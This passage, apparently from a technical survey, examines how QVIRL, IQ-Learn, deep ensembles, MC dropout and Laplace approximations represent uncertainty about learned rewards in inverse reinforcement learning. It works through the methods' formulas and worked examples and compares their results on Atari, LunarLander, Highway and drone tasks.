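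The first bracket is the log probability of the demonstrated action for β = 1, and the second is the implied reward. Minimising this objective is behavioural cloning with a squared penalty on the implied reward, much like AVRIL under its Proposition 1. The objective also closely resembles ValueWalk's. With independent Gaussian priors on the recorded rewards, the soft maximum and no determinant, ValueWalk would sample from a density whose logarithm has the same two terms. IQ-Learn looks for the peak of such a density, so it returns a single Q-function and does not measure how well other Q-functions fit the data.

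IQ-Learn works on much larger problems because it needs only one Q-function. Given one demonstration of a simulated humanoid robot walking, it scored 5,227, against 5,313 for the demonstrator and 645 for the next best method. With 20 demonstrations per game, it learned from screen images to match the demonstrator at the Atari game Space Invaders and nearly match it at Pong and Breakout. Its rewards for Hopper, the one-legged robot, had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. Garg and colleagues caution that these rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they may not carry over to a different environment. The Atari results show that the inverse operator can be used to learn from images. QVIRL combines the operator with variational inference to avoid ValueWalk's long sampling runs.

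## Can variational inference keep the uncertainty about Q-values?

QVIRL, which Bajgar and colleagues presented in August 2026, combines parts of AVRIL and ValueWalk. It fits a distribution by gradient descent, as AVRIL does, so it needs no long sampling runs. It also works with optimal Q-values and converts them into rewards with the inverse Bellman operator, as ValueWalk does. Because the rewards follow directly from the Q-values, QVIRL doesn't need the extra term that AVRIL uses to keep its rewards consistent with its single Q-function.

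Three calculations in this design have no convenient exact answer. The inverse Bellman operator contains a maximum, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. The likelihood averages a softmax over uncertain Q-values, and that average has no closed form. In a continuous environment, the prior covers infinitely many states.

### A joint Gaussian over Q-values

For each state-action pair, QVIRL's encoder outputs a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding, which is a short list of numbers (four in the experiments) describing the pair. A kernel turns the similarity of two embeddings into a covariance between the two Q-values. Together, these define a joint Gaussian over the Q-values of any finite set of state-action pairs. In a small environment, a table of means and a covariance matrix can replace the network.

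The covariances matter because a demonstrator's choices depend only on differences between Q-values. As with potential shaping, the data can determine how much better one action is than another while leaving the level of both almost unknown. Suppose two actions have Q-values with a standard deviation of 5 each. If their correlation is 0.99, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.7. An approximation that treats them as independent gives 7.1, and can reduce it only by understating the uncertainty about the Q-values themselves.

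The covariance between Q-values at successive states also matters, because a reward is the difference between one Q-value and the discounted value of the next state. If the two tend to be too high or too low together, most of the error cancels. The resulting rewards are also correlated with each other, whereas AVRIL's encoder gives each state's reward an independent error.

### The maximum of several Gaussians

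To get a reward, QVIRL needs the distribution of the next state's value, which is the largest of its Q-values. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for the case of two jointly normal variables. Let them have means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance c. With ω² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c and ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω, the mean m and variance v of the larger one are

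$$m = \mu_1\Phi(\nu) + \mu_2\Phi(-\nu) + \omega\,\varphi(\nu)$$

$$v = (\mu_1^2+\sigma_1^2)\,\Phi(\nu) + (\mu_2^2+\sigma_2^2)\,\Phi(-\nu) + (\mu_1+\mu_2)\,\omega\,\varphi(\nu) - m^2$$

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution, so Φ(ν) is the probability that the first variable is larger.

If two independent Q-values have means 1 and 0 and both have variance 1, then ω = 1.41, ν = 0.71, Φ(ν) = 0.76 and φ(ν) = 0.31. The mean of the maximum is 0.76 + 0 + 1.41 × 0.31 = 1.20. The variance is 2 × 0.76 + 1 × 0.24 + 1 × 0.44 − 1.20², which is about 0.76. The mean is above 1 because the second action is sometimes better. The variance is below 1 because a low value of one action matters less when the other can take its place.

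Bajgar and colleagues also offer a simpler rule, max-mean, which replaces the maximum with the Q-value of the action that has the highest mean. In this example, it gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. They recommend starting with this rule when implementing the method. On a 3 × 3 grid, they found that it caused no error in most states, but in two states where the best next action was uncertain, it underestimated the next state's value and so overestimated the reward.

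With more than two actions, QVIRL applies the formula repeatedly. It treats the maximum of the first two as a Gaussian, takes the maximum of that and the third, and so on. The result can depend on the order, though it hardly does in this example. With a third independent action of mean 0 and variance 1, the mean of the maximum is 1.332 if the new action comes last and 1.328 if the action with mean 1 comes last.

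### The derived reward distribution

Once the next state's value is Gaussian, the reward is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables and is therefore Gaussian too. If the action always leads to the same next state s', its mean and variance are

$$\mu_R = \mu_Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mu_V(s')$$

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_Q^2(s,a) - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Q(s,a), V(s')\big) + \gamma^2\sigma_V^2(s')$$

where μ_V and σ_V² come from Clark's formula. If there are several possible next states, the terms become averages over them.

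For the covariance, QVIRL treats V(s') as a weighted average of the Q-values in s'. In the example with two actions, the weights are 0.76 and 0.24, the probabilities that each action is the better one. Suppose that Q(s,a) has mean 2 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.8 with the first action's Q-value and 0.2 with the second's. The covariance with V(s') is then 0.76 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.66. With γ = 0.9, the two rules give:

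| | Clark's formula | Max-mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of next state's value | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Variance of next state's value | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Mean of reward | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Variance of reward | 0.43 | 0.37 |

If all the Q-values were independent, the reward's variance under Clark's formula would be 1.62, almost four times as large.

When rewards depend only on the state, QVIRL can, like ValueWalk, use one value per state instead of one Q-value per action. With one Q-value per action, the covariance matrix of the rewards would be singular, because all actions in a state would share the same reward.

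A Gaussian can match the mean and variance of a reward but not its skew. The maximum of several variables usually has a longer tail on the high side, and the reward subtracts this maximum, so its longer tail is on the low side. Bajgar and colleagues found this skew in many of the reward distributions that ValueWalk sampled on a 3 × 3 grid. QVIRL's Gaussians roughly matched the means and variances but not the skew. Missing the skew matters for VaR and CVaR, which depend on how likely very low rewards are.

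### The probability of a demonstrated action

To fit the demonstrations, QVIRL needs the probability of each demonstrated action, averaged over its uncertain Q-values:

$$p(a \mid s;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\left[\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}\right]$$

One could estimate this average by sampling Q-values, but Bajgar and colleagues found that doing so during training made it unstable and led to worse apprentice policies, though they did not tune this version extensively. They instead use a formula from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, who developed it for image classifiers and similar networks:

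$$p(a \mid s;\theta) \approx \left[\sum_b \exp\left(-\frac{\beta(\mu_a - \mu_b)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{3}{\pi^2}\beta^2 v_{ab}}}\right)\right]^{-1}$$

where v_ab is the variance of the difference between the two Q-values. The more uncertain the difference is, the more the formula shrinks it. If the means are 1 and 0 and β = 1, the first action has a probability of 0.73 when there is no uncertainty. With independent variances of 1, the probability falls to 0.69. With a correlation of 0.9 between the Q-values, it is back up to almost 0.73.

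With two actions, the softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between their Q-values, and the formula is a well-known approximation of a sigmoid's average. For more actions, Lu and colleagues rewrite the softmax in terms of sigmoids for pairs of actions and average each sigmoid separately. Putting these averages into the rewritten expression only approximates the average of the whole expression. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) derives a simpler version that also ignores the uncertainty about the alternative actions. QVIRL uses the most detailed of Lu and colleagues' three versions, which includes the variances and covariances of all the actions' Q-values.

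Bajgar and colleagues checked the formula against averages of 10,000 samples and found it reasonably accurate, though less accurate as the correlation between Q-values decreased. But they tested it with only two actions, for which averaging the sigmoids separately introduces no error, and their environments have at least four. Lu and colleagues leave measuring the error to future work.

With three or more actions, the approximate probabilities may also not add up to 1. Suppose three actions have mean Q-values of 2, 0 and 0, the first two are known exactly, and the third has a standard deviation of 5. With β = 1, the formula gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.11 and 0.25, which total 0.97. Lu and colleagues rescale the probabilities to total 1, but the formula in the QVIRL paper omits this step, so training can raise the probability of a demonstrated action partly by raising the total.

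### A loss that resembles the evidence lower bound

In a small environment with known transition probabilities, QVIRL minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\left(q_\theta(R)\,\|\,p(R)\right) - \sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log p(a \mid s;\theta)$$

The divergence compares the derived reward distribution with the prior across all states and actions, including those the demonstrator never visited. Both distributions are Gaussian, so the divergence has an exact formula. Gradient descent on this loss changes the means, standard deviations and covariances of the Q-values, and the reward distribution changes with them.

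Bajgar and colleagues describe this loss as similar to the evidence lower bound. The bound uses the average log probability, but QVIRL uses the log of the average probability, which is never smaller. Its loss is therefore not a true bound, and minimising it doesn't necessarily bring the distribution closer to the posterior.

With little data, this may not matter much. In the earlier example where someone chooses A over B three times, the exact posterior assigns probabilities of 0.04, 0.23 and 0.73 to reward differences of −1, 0 and 1. Minimising a loss like QVIRL's over all distributions on these three values gives 0.08, 0.23 and 0.69.

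With more data, the two can differ completely. Suppose the person chooses A 100 times and B 100 times. Bayes' rule then makes a reward difference of 0 almost certain, because it is about 27 billion times as probable as either alternative. But a QVIRL-type loss is smallest when the distribution stays at the prior, because the average probability of choosing A is then 0.5, which fits the record as well as possible, and the divergence from the prior is zero. Averaging each choice separately is like assuming that the person draws a new reward difference before every choice, so a mixed record is no evidence against any particular difference.

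If a demonstrator often chooses different actions in the same state, QVIRL could therefore overestimate the uncertainty about how those actions compare. QVIRL's intervals were well calibrated on small random grids, but those tests used at most 25 demonstrated steps across 64 cells, too few to reveal this problem.

### The prior term in continuous environments

With continuous states, QVIRL can't compute the divergence over every state. The prior is a Gaussian process, as in AVRIL, so QVIRL can evaluate the divergence on small batches instead. Each batch contains demonstrated transitions and auxiliary ones, which can come from the apprentice policy, a random policy or an existing dataset. These other sources are valid because the inverse Bellman operator holds for any action, including bad ones. For a batch of demonstrated transitions B_exp, and a combined batch B_all that adds the auxiliary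 ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda}{|B_{\mathrm{all}}|}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q_\theta(R_{B_{\mathrm{all}}})\,\|\,p(R_{B_{\mathrm{all}}})\right) - \sum_{(s,a)\in B_{\mathrm{exp}}}\log p(a \mid s;\theta)$$

Bajgar and colleagues call AVRIL's sensitivity to its hyperparameter λ a major weakness and write that QVIRL has "no such hyperparameter". On a 3 × 3 grid, raising AVRIL's λ from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to almost zero in eight of nine states, and lowering λ to 0.1 returned the distribution essentially to the prior. QVIRL has no weight that ties rewards to Q-values, and in its tabular version Bayes' rule fixes the balance between the prior and the data. But the continuous version has a λ that sets this balance, as they acknowledge in their appendix. They describe QVIRL as robust to the choice of λ.

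Like AVRIL's objective, QVIRL's batch loss counts the prior repeatedly, so λ also affects how QVIRL responds to more data. Duplicating every demonstration leaves the batches the same on average, so with a fixed λ the best-fitting distribution doesn't change. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior would narrow if the duplicates were treated as new observations. To match this, λ would have to shrink as demonstrations accumulate. With a fixed λ, new demonstrations can change the distribution by showing new states or different choices, but not by confirming what earlier ones showed.

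The auxiliary transitions determine where the reward distribution is tied to the prior. The loss contains no term for the rewards in regions that neither these transitions nor the demonstrations reach. An exact Gaussian process posterior would return to the prior far from the data, but QVIRL's encoder extrapolates like any neural network and could output a narrow distribution around a wrong value. The problem is more severe for AVRIL, which was designed to learn from demonstrations alone. Supplying transitions from outside the demonstrations reduces the problem for QVIRL, but may be impossible in medicine.

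### Lunar Lander and Highway

Bajgar and colleagues tested the continuous version on LunarLander and on Highway, a simulated drive on a multi-lane road. In Highway, the learner sees the positions and speeds of its own car and the four nearest ones, and can change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. They compared QVIRL with AVRIL, behavioural cloning, IQ-Learn and an ensemble of IQ-Learn models. They included the ensemble to test whether several point estimates give the same benefits as QVIRL's distribution. They ran each method ten times, with a different subset of the demonstrations each time.

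| Environment | With few demonstrations | With the most demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | QVIRL approaches the expert's return first and varies less between runs | All methods reach the expert's level with 15 trajectories |
| Highway | Same pattern | All methods reach the expert's level with 3 trajectories |

Similarly, QVIRL assigned a high probability to the expert's actions in held-out trajectories after a single demonstration, while the other methods overfitted at first and became competitive with more data. QVIRL's advantage is therefore largest when demonstrations are scarce, which is also when uncertainty about the reward is greatest.

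QVIRL trained in 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, while ValueWalk took hours, even though QVIRL's networks were larger (two hidden layers of 128 units). The tests do not include *MAVRL*, the other recent method with a variational distribution over rewards.

Some of QVIRL's settings required information that a user might not have. Bajgar and colleagues set the standard deviation of the reward prior to 50 for LunarLander and 1 for Highway, to roughly match the size of the true rewards. They then let training adjust this scale, along with how quickly rewards change between states under the prior. This makes the prior penalty easier to reduce, because training can shrink the divergence by moving the prior towards the fitted distribution as well as the reverse.

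They also gave QVIRL the same β they had used to generate the demonstrations. In a separate test on grids, they trained it with four values of β for each of four types of demonstrator, ranging from random to optimal, and measured how much probability it gave to the best action. With little data, QVIRL did best with a β that implied a less rational demonstrator than the real one. With more data, using the correct β mattered more, and a slight underestimate was generally safer than an overestimate. Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β doesn't change the ranking of policies applies to unlimited data, so it doesn't contradict these findings.

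A distribution over Q-values also helps a learner decide which demonstrations to request. In LunarLander, using it to choose starting states worked much better than choosing them at random. On random grids, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10 requests.

### Atari games from screen images

For Pong and Space Invaders, QVIRL received 20 demonstration trajectories per game. A convolutional network processed screen images in the same format as for Bayesian REX and passed the result to the rest of the encoder. Bajgar and colleagues trained the whole network together from scratch. Training on one graphics processor took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders. The table shows the average game score and the log-likelihood of the expert's actions in five held-out trajectories, with standard errors across runs.

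| Method | Pong: score | Log-likelihood | Space Invaders: score | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.81 ± 0.49 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 ± 0.05 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.43 ± 2.27 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 ± 1.79 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.79 ± 3.80 | 658 ± 34 | −18.62 ± 0.07 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.09 ± 0.12 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 ± 1.04 |

QVIRL's scores are close to those of IQ-Learn, which had the highest average in both games. In Space Invaders, QVIRL trails IQ-Learn by 39 points, which is less than the difference's standard error of about 52. QVIRL's 43-point lead over AVRIL is also smaller than its standard error. In Pong, behavioural cloning does about as well as QVIRL, so the game barely distinguishes the methods, except for AVRIL, which fails. The scores show that keeping a distribution over Q-values need not make the apprentice policy much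 worse.

The log-likelihoods differ much more, and QVIRL has the best one in both games. If they are averages per action, as their size suggests, behavioural cloning's −14.81 in Pong corresponds to a probability of less than one in a million, so it was often extremely confident in the wrong action. Guessing uniformly among the six actions available in each game would score −1.79, better than every result in the table. The numbers therefore mostly reflect how confident each method was when it was wrong.

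QVIRL also has an advantage in how the log-likelihood is calculated. Its predictions average over uncertain Q-values, which makes them less extreme, whereas the other methods predict from a single set of scores. Dividing those scores by a constant, a standard correction for overconfident classifiers called temperature scaling, would make their predictions less extreme too. Lu and colleagues note that the simplest version of their formula resembles temperature scaling with a different constant for each input. Without a comparison against rescaled versions of the other methods, it's unclear how much of QVIRL's advantage comes from representing which Q-values are uncertain and how much from making less extreme predictions everywhere.

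Neither column of results tests the reward distribution. The scores and predictions both come from the Q-values, and these games have no exact reward posterior to compare the distribution with.

Bajgar and colleagues call QVIRL the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to demonstrate training from raw pixels. The claim holds if limited to methods that infer rewards from a demonstrator's choice of actions and train the image network at the same time. Six years earlier, Brown and colleagues had presented Bayesian REX as Bayesian reward inference from visual demonstrations, but it relies on rankings and frozen image features.

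QVIRL's prior for these games also relies heavily on human design. A Gaussian process needs a kernel that specifies which situations should have similar rewards, and comparing screens pixel by pixel is a poor way to judge this. Bajgar and colleagues therefore combined comparisons of small image patches, movement between successive frames, the coarse layout of the screen, and the raw pixels. They set the weights separately for each game. In Pong, patches and movement each got 45%, and for Space Invaders they added a finer level of layout because the enemies are spread across the screen. Another kernel compares actions by hand-specified features, such as the direction of movement and whether the player fires. These kernels stayed fixed during training, so applying QVIRL to a new game would mean deciding again what makes two screens similar.

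## Can ensembles, dropout or Laplace approximations stand in for a reward posterior?

QVIRL needs its own architecture and loss, as well as a hand-designed kernel. Adding an uncertainty estimate to an ordinary reward network, trained on preferences as in T-REX, is easier. Researchers can train several copies of the network (an ensemble), switch off random parts of one network (dropout), or measure how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights (a Laplace approximation). Each method produces a surrogate posterior, a spread of reward predictions that people use as if it came from Bayes' rule.

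### Training several networks

The networks in an ensemble train on the same preferences but start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders. To estimate the uncertainty about a trajectory's return, one adds up the trajectory's rewards under each network and compares the totals.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks, each trained on the full dataset. Older ensembles often trained each network on a bootstrap sample of N random draws with replacement from N examples. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their networks worse. Each of their networks also predicts a variance, which gave better uncertainty estimates on a toy problem than the spread of predictions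 from networks without a variance output. Preference data contain no reward values to fit such a variance to, so reward ensembles usually rely on the spread alone.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule weights each candidate network by its prior probability and its fit to the data, so the weight tends to concentrate on the single best candidate as data accumulate. An ensemble averages its members equally however much data there is, which can work better if none of the candidates is exactly right.

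An ordinary ensemble has no prior to make its members disagree where data are missing. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if every observed reward is zero, all the members may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in unvisited states. They instead give each member a fixed random network and a trainable one, and fit the sum of the two to the data. The trainable network learns to compensate for the random one where there are data, but elsewhere the random network still affects the predictions, so the members disagree.

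If each member also gets its own noisy copy of the data, this procedure draws exact posterior samples for linear models with Gaussian noise. Suppose a reward has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and someone measures it as 2 with a noise variance of 1. The posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5. In an ordinary ensemble with a matching penalty on its weights, every member would estimate 1. In the modified version, each member averages a random draw from the prior and a noisy measurement centred on 2. These averages have mean 1 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, which matches the posterior. The samples are no longer exact for a Bradley-Terry model, because preferences are yes-or-no answers rather than measurements with Gaussian noise.

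### Random masks, and why their spread need not shrink

Dropout was introduced to prevent overfitting, and it multiplies a network's units by a random mask of zeros and ones during training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving the masks on at prediction time, running the network many times on the same input, and using the mean and variance of the outputs as the prediction and its uncertainty. A reward network should keep the same mask for a whole trajectory, because if the mask changed at every step, the errors would partly cancel when the rewards were summed.

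Gal and Ghahramani argue that dropout is Bayesian because training with dropout and a penalty on large weights approximately performs variational inference. The approximating distribution consists of copies of the trained network with random units removed, and it approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. If so, anyone who has trained a network with dropout already has an approximate posterior.

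In a 2016 workshop paper, Ian Osband objected that the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended his derivation. They consider a network that outputs the sum of K weights, each of which dropout removes with probability p. If the network learns to predict a set of numbers with mean ȳ, the variance of its output after training is

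$$\mathrm{Var}[f] = \frac{K\,p\,(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{\left(K(1-p)+p\right)^2}$$

This formula doesn't depend on the amount of data or its variation. With K = 500, p = 0.5 and ȳ = 10, it gives a variance of 0.20. Verdoja and Kyrki trained such a network on 3,200 numbers and measured a variance of 0.21 when the numbers had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.25 when the standard deviation was 10. With a flat prior, the posterior variance of the mean would be about 0.0003 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, and doubling the data would halve both.

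The variance also grows with the square of the predicted value, which is awkward for rewards. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect comparisons between trajectories of equal length, but it can change dropout's uncertainty about them. In a larger network, Verdoja and Kyrki found that the result depended on whether the last layer had a bias term, a constant that dropout doesn't change. When it did, the network used the bias term to predict a constant function, and the spread of its predictions vanished.

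Osband and colleagues prove a more general version of the objection. If the dropout rate and weight penalty are fixed, duplicating the dataset doesn't change the dropout distribution, much as duplicating demonstrations doesn't change QVIRL's batch loss.

One reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) does this by gradient descent, together with the weights, so the spread can respond to the amount of data. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation but note that it comes with no guarantee about the remaining error. Another reply is to use dropout only to rank inputs by uncertainty. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), dropout's uncertainty scores fell within a narrow range. Such scores may be good enough for choosing the most uncertain input, but they are less useful when their absolute size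 matters, as it does for a low quantile of a policy's return.

The variational argument has problems too. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, show that its Kullback-Leibler divergence is undefined, because dropout puts all its probability on a set of weights that has zero probability under the true posterior. They derive a replacement objective as a limit of the earlier workarounds. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, tested dropout on a ten-weight model whose posterior has an exact formula. None of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) versions of the model that dropout could produce was the true one.

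That alone isn't decisive, since an ensemble of five networks would almost certainly miss the exact truth too. Le Folgoc and colleagues' stronger criticism is that one trained set of weights fixes all 1,024 versions, which differ only in which weights are zero. The peaks of the distribution therefore come from the design of dropout rather than from the data. For example, if no comparison depends on a feature, the penalty pushes its weight to zero, so masking it changes nothing. Dropout then shows no uncertainty about that feature, although the posterior would be as wide as the prior.

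### A Gaussian from the curvature of the loss

The Laplace approximation for neural networks goes back to a 1992 paper by David MacKay, according to appliedAI's *robustly representing uncertainty through sampling*, a set of seminar slides. One first trains the network to find the most probable weights ŵ, then fits a Gaussian whose width depends on how sharply the log posterior curves there:

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\left(\hat w,\, H^{-1}\right), \qquad H = -\nabla^2 \log\left[p(\mathcal{P}\mid w)\,p(w)\right]\Big|_{w=\hat w}$$

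A sharp peak gives a large H and a narrow Gaussian. For a network with a million weights, H would have a trillion entries, so people often apply the method only to the last layer. With frozen features, a Gaussian prior with covariance S and the Bradley-Terry likelihood, H is

$$H = S^{-1} + \beta^2\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,x_{ij}x_{ij}^\top$$

where x_ij is the difference between the two trajectories' feature sums and p_ij is the predicted probability of the observed preference. The variance of a trajectory's return is then ΦᵀH⁻¹Φ, where Φ is its feature sum. With the 64 features of Bayesian REX, this requires inverting one 64 × 64 matrix instead of running a long chain. In directions that no comparison touches, the sum is zero and the full prior variance remains. As in Bayesian REX, the result contains no uncertainty about the features themselves.

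With a single weight, one can calculate the Laplace approximation by hand. Suppose that trajectory A has one more unit of a feature than trajectory B, the reward is w times that feature, β = 1, and w has a standard normal prior. Someone prefers A to B three times. The derivative of the log posterior is 3(1 − p) − w, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is zero at ŵ = 0.88, where p = 0.71. The curvature is H = 1 + 3 × 0.71 × 0.29 = 1.62, so the approximation is a Gaussian with mean 0.88 and variance 1/1.62 = 0.62. It gives a 13% chance that w is negative, which would mean the person doesn't favour the feature. Numerical integration of the exact posterior gives 12%.

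The next table compares the standard deviation of w under this approximation with the spread the other methods give when they minimise the same loss. Dropout here sets the weight to zero half the time.

| Preferences | Laplace | Ensemble, different seeds | Ensemble, resampled data | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A three times | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| A 100 times, B 100 times | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

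The Laplace column closely follows the exact posterior, whose standard deviation in the second row is 0.80. Different seeds produce no spread because the loss has only one minimum and every ensemble member converges to it. Resampling gives the right spread when there are many mixed preferences, but none after three identical ones, since every resample is the same. Dropout has its largest spread in the second row only because the trained weight is largest there.

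An ensemble does worst when the reward model has only one weight. The loss of a deep network has many minima, and networks that reach different minima can agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. A Laplace approximation describes only the area around one minimum.

The Laplace approximation can also fail when the posterior has only one peak. Suppose the feature sums of A and B differ by 10 instead of 1, as can easily happen with long trajectories. Three preferences for A now almost rule out a negative w but barely constrain the size of a positive one, so the exact posterior looks like the right half of the prior. Its mean is 0.89, and the probability that w is negative is 0.6%. The Laplace approximation is a symmetric Gaussian centered at 0.42, under which that probability is 17%. Rankings without errors, like those Brown and colleagues used, tend to produce such one-sided posteriors.

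### The comparison on Atari games

In an appendix to the Bayesian REX paper, Brown and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble and with dropout, but not with a Laplace approximation. The ensemble was five T-REX networks with different starting weights, trained on different snippets of the same 12 demonstrations. The dropout network had the same basic architecture as Bayesian REX and learned from full trajectories. A random mask removed each of its last-layer weights with probability 0.5, and it used 50 masks at prediction time. The table shows the game scores of agents trained on the learned rewards. Bayesian REX has two rewards, so the table gives the lower and higher of their scores.

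| Game | Bayesian REX | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,505–5,870 | 5,925 | 7,243 |
| Breakout | 391–393 | 254 | 53 |
| Enduro | 135–488 | 282 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 606–735 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 961–1,119 | 1,165 | 388 |

Dropout did best in Beam Rider and was worst or tied for worst in the other four games. The ensemble roughly matched Bayesian REX in Beam Rider and Space Invaders. It failed completely in Seaquest, where a single T-REX network had done well, so the outcome may depend heavily on the training run. Brown and colleagues don't report the variation between runs.

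The dropout network also lacked the self-supervised tasks that helped train Bayesian REX's features. This difference doesn't fully explain the gap, because Bayesian REX still did far better in Breakout and Seaquest when its features were trained on rankings alone.

These scores test the rewards that the agents optimised, but not the spread around them. To test the spread, Brown and colleagues computed the 5% value at risk over each policy's predicted returns, as a lower bound on its return. They ran each policy 100 times and predicted the return of each run with every network or mask. The policies included an idle policy, which never acts and scores zero, and four checkpoints of an agent trained on the true game score, taken after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 updates. Later checkpoints always scored higher, so their bounds should be higher too. The units differ between methods and games, so the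 bounds can only be compared within the same game and method.

| Game | Ensemble: first checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Idle | Dropout: first checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −120 | −304 | −5,644 | −1.5 | 11 | −3,386 |
| Breakout | −506 | −2,140 | −95,987 | 5.2 | 28.5 | 3,912 |
| Enduro | −138 | 270 | −3,876 | 398 | 422 | 850 |
| Seaquest | −321 | −837 | −28,210 | 49.5 | 214 | 10,479 |
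| Space Invaders | −137 | 9 | −312 | 0.8 | 15.6 | −8.6 |

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, the ensemble's bound was lower for the last checkpoint than for the first. In Beam Rider, the last checkpoint actually scored 2,665 and the first 454. The ensemble's average prediction rose from 0 to 282, so the spread of its predictions caused the reversal. In Breakout and Seaquest, the average predictions were also in the wrong order.

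Part of the problem is that there are only five networks. If one predicts much lower returns than the others, its 100 runs make up the lowest 20% of the 500 values. The 5% quantile falls among them, so the bound depends on that network alone. Brown and colleagues also subtracted each network's average prediction for the first checkpoint from all its predictions. This removes most of the disagreement about that checkpoint but not about the others, which makes the others look riskier by comparison.

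The paper calls the ensemble's predictions for Enduro and Space Invaders good. In Space Invaders, they are good for the checkpoints and the idle policy. But the two agents trained on Bayesian REX's rewards, with true scores of 1,144 and 928, have bounds of −392 and −387, below the idle policy's bound. The ensemble is so uncertain about behaviour better than the demonstrations that its bound can't distinguish such behaviour from bad behaviour.

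Dropout's errors run the other way. Its bounds rank all four checkpoints correctly in every game, but in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest they put the idle policy far above the best checkpoint. In Breakout and Seaquest, the idle policy lasted for 99,994 steps, long enough for small mistaken rewards to add up. Averaging over masks does little to correct such a mistake, because all 50 masks use the same trained weights. If most features add to the idle policy's return, nearly every mask will give it a high total. The ensemble did better here, rating the idle policy below all four checkpoints in every game. (Bayesian REX's own bound also overrated idling in Seaquest.)

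Brown and colleagues conclude that dropout sometimes works in practice. They also cite Osband's objection to calling it Bayesian, and suggest trying fixes such as the one from Hron and colleagues.

### Disagreement as a signal in robotics and control

In robotics, reward ensembles mainly help choose what to explore or which question to ask. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a small drone to perform manoeuvres such as continuous loops. Their method, REC (Reward Ensemble under Confidence), uses the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions to compute the probability that one flight is better than another. Where the networks' predictions differ, it also adds a random bonus to the reward, averaging about 0.8 standard deviations, so that the drone tries manoeuvres that need more feedback. In simulation, REC reached 88.4%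 of the performance achieved with a hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference-based method, and the learned policies then worked on a real drone.

The ensemble is useful here, but its spread is partly a design choice. Merk and colleagues found that the networks can collapse to identical predictions, so they added a loss that pushes the average standard deviation towards a preset target. They also reset the worst network before each round of reward training. The spread can still show where the networks disagree more than usual, but its average size is a poor measure of how much the preferences constrain the reward. Like AVRIL's encoder, REC also treats the errors at successive steps as independent, so it can understate the uncertainty about a flight's total reward.

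Disagreement about a preference also differs from disagreement about a reward. *S-EPOA* (2024) derives an approximate result that networks disagree more about which of two segments is better as the segments' true returns get closer, even if the uncertainty about each return stays the same. Suppose each network estimates every return with an independent error of standard deviation 1. If the true returns are equal, the predicted preference probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.26 across networks. If the true returns differ by 4, the standard deviation is 0.06. A learner that asks about the pairs its networks disagree on most will therefore tend to choose near-ties, which are hard for people to judge.

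When the answers contain noise, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses this kind of signal, the variance of the predicted preference across ten ensemble members. For noiseless answers, it replaces the ensemble with an exact check. It uses linear programming to find the largest and smallest difference in return under reward weights consistent with the earlier answers. A question counts as informative only if these two values have opposite signs, so a near-tie whose winner is already certain would fail the check.

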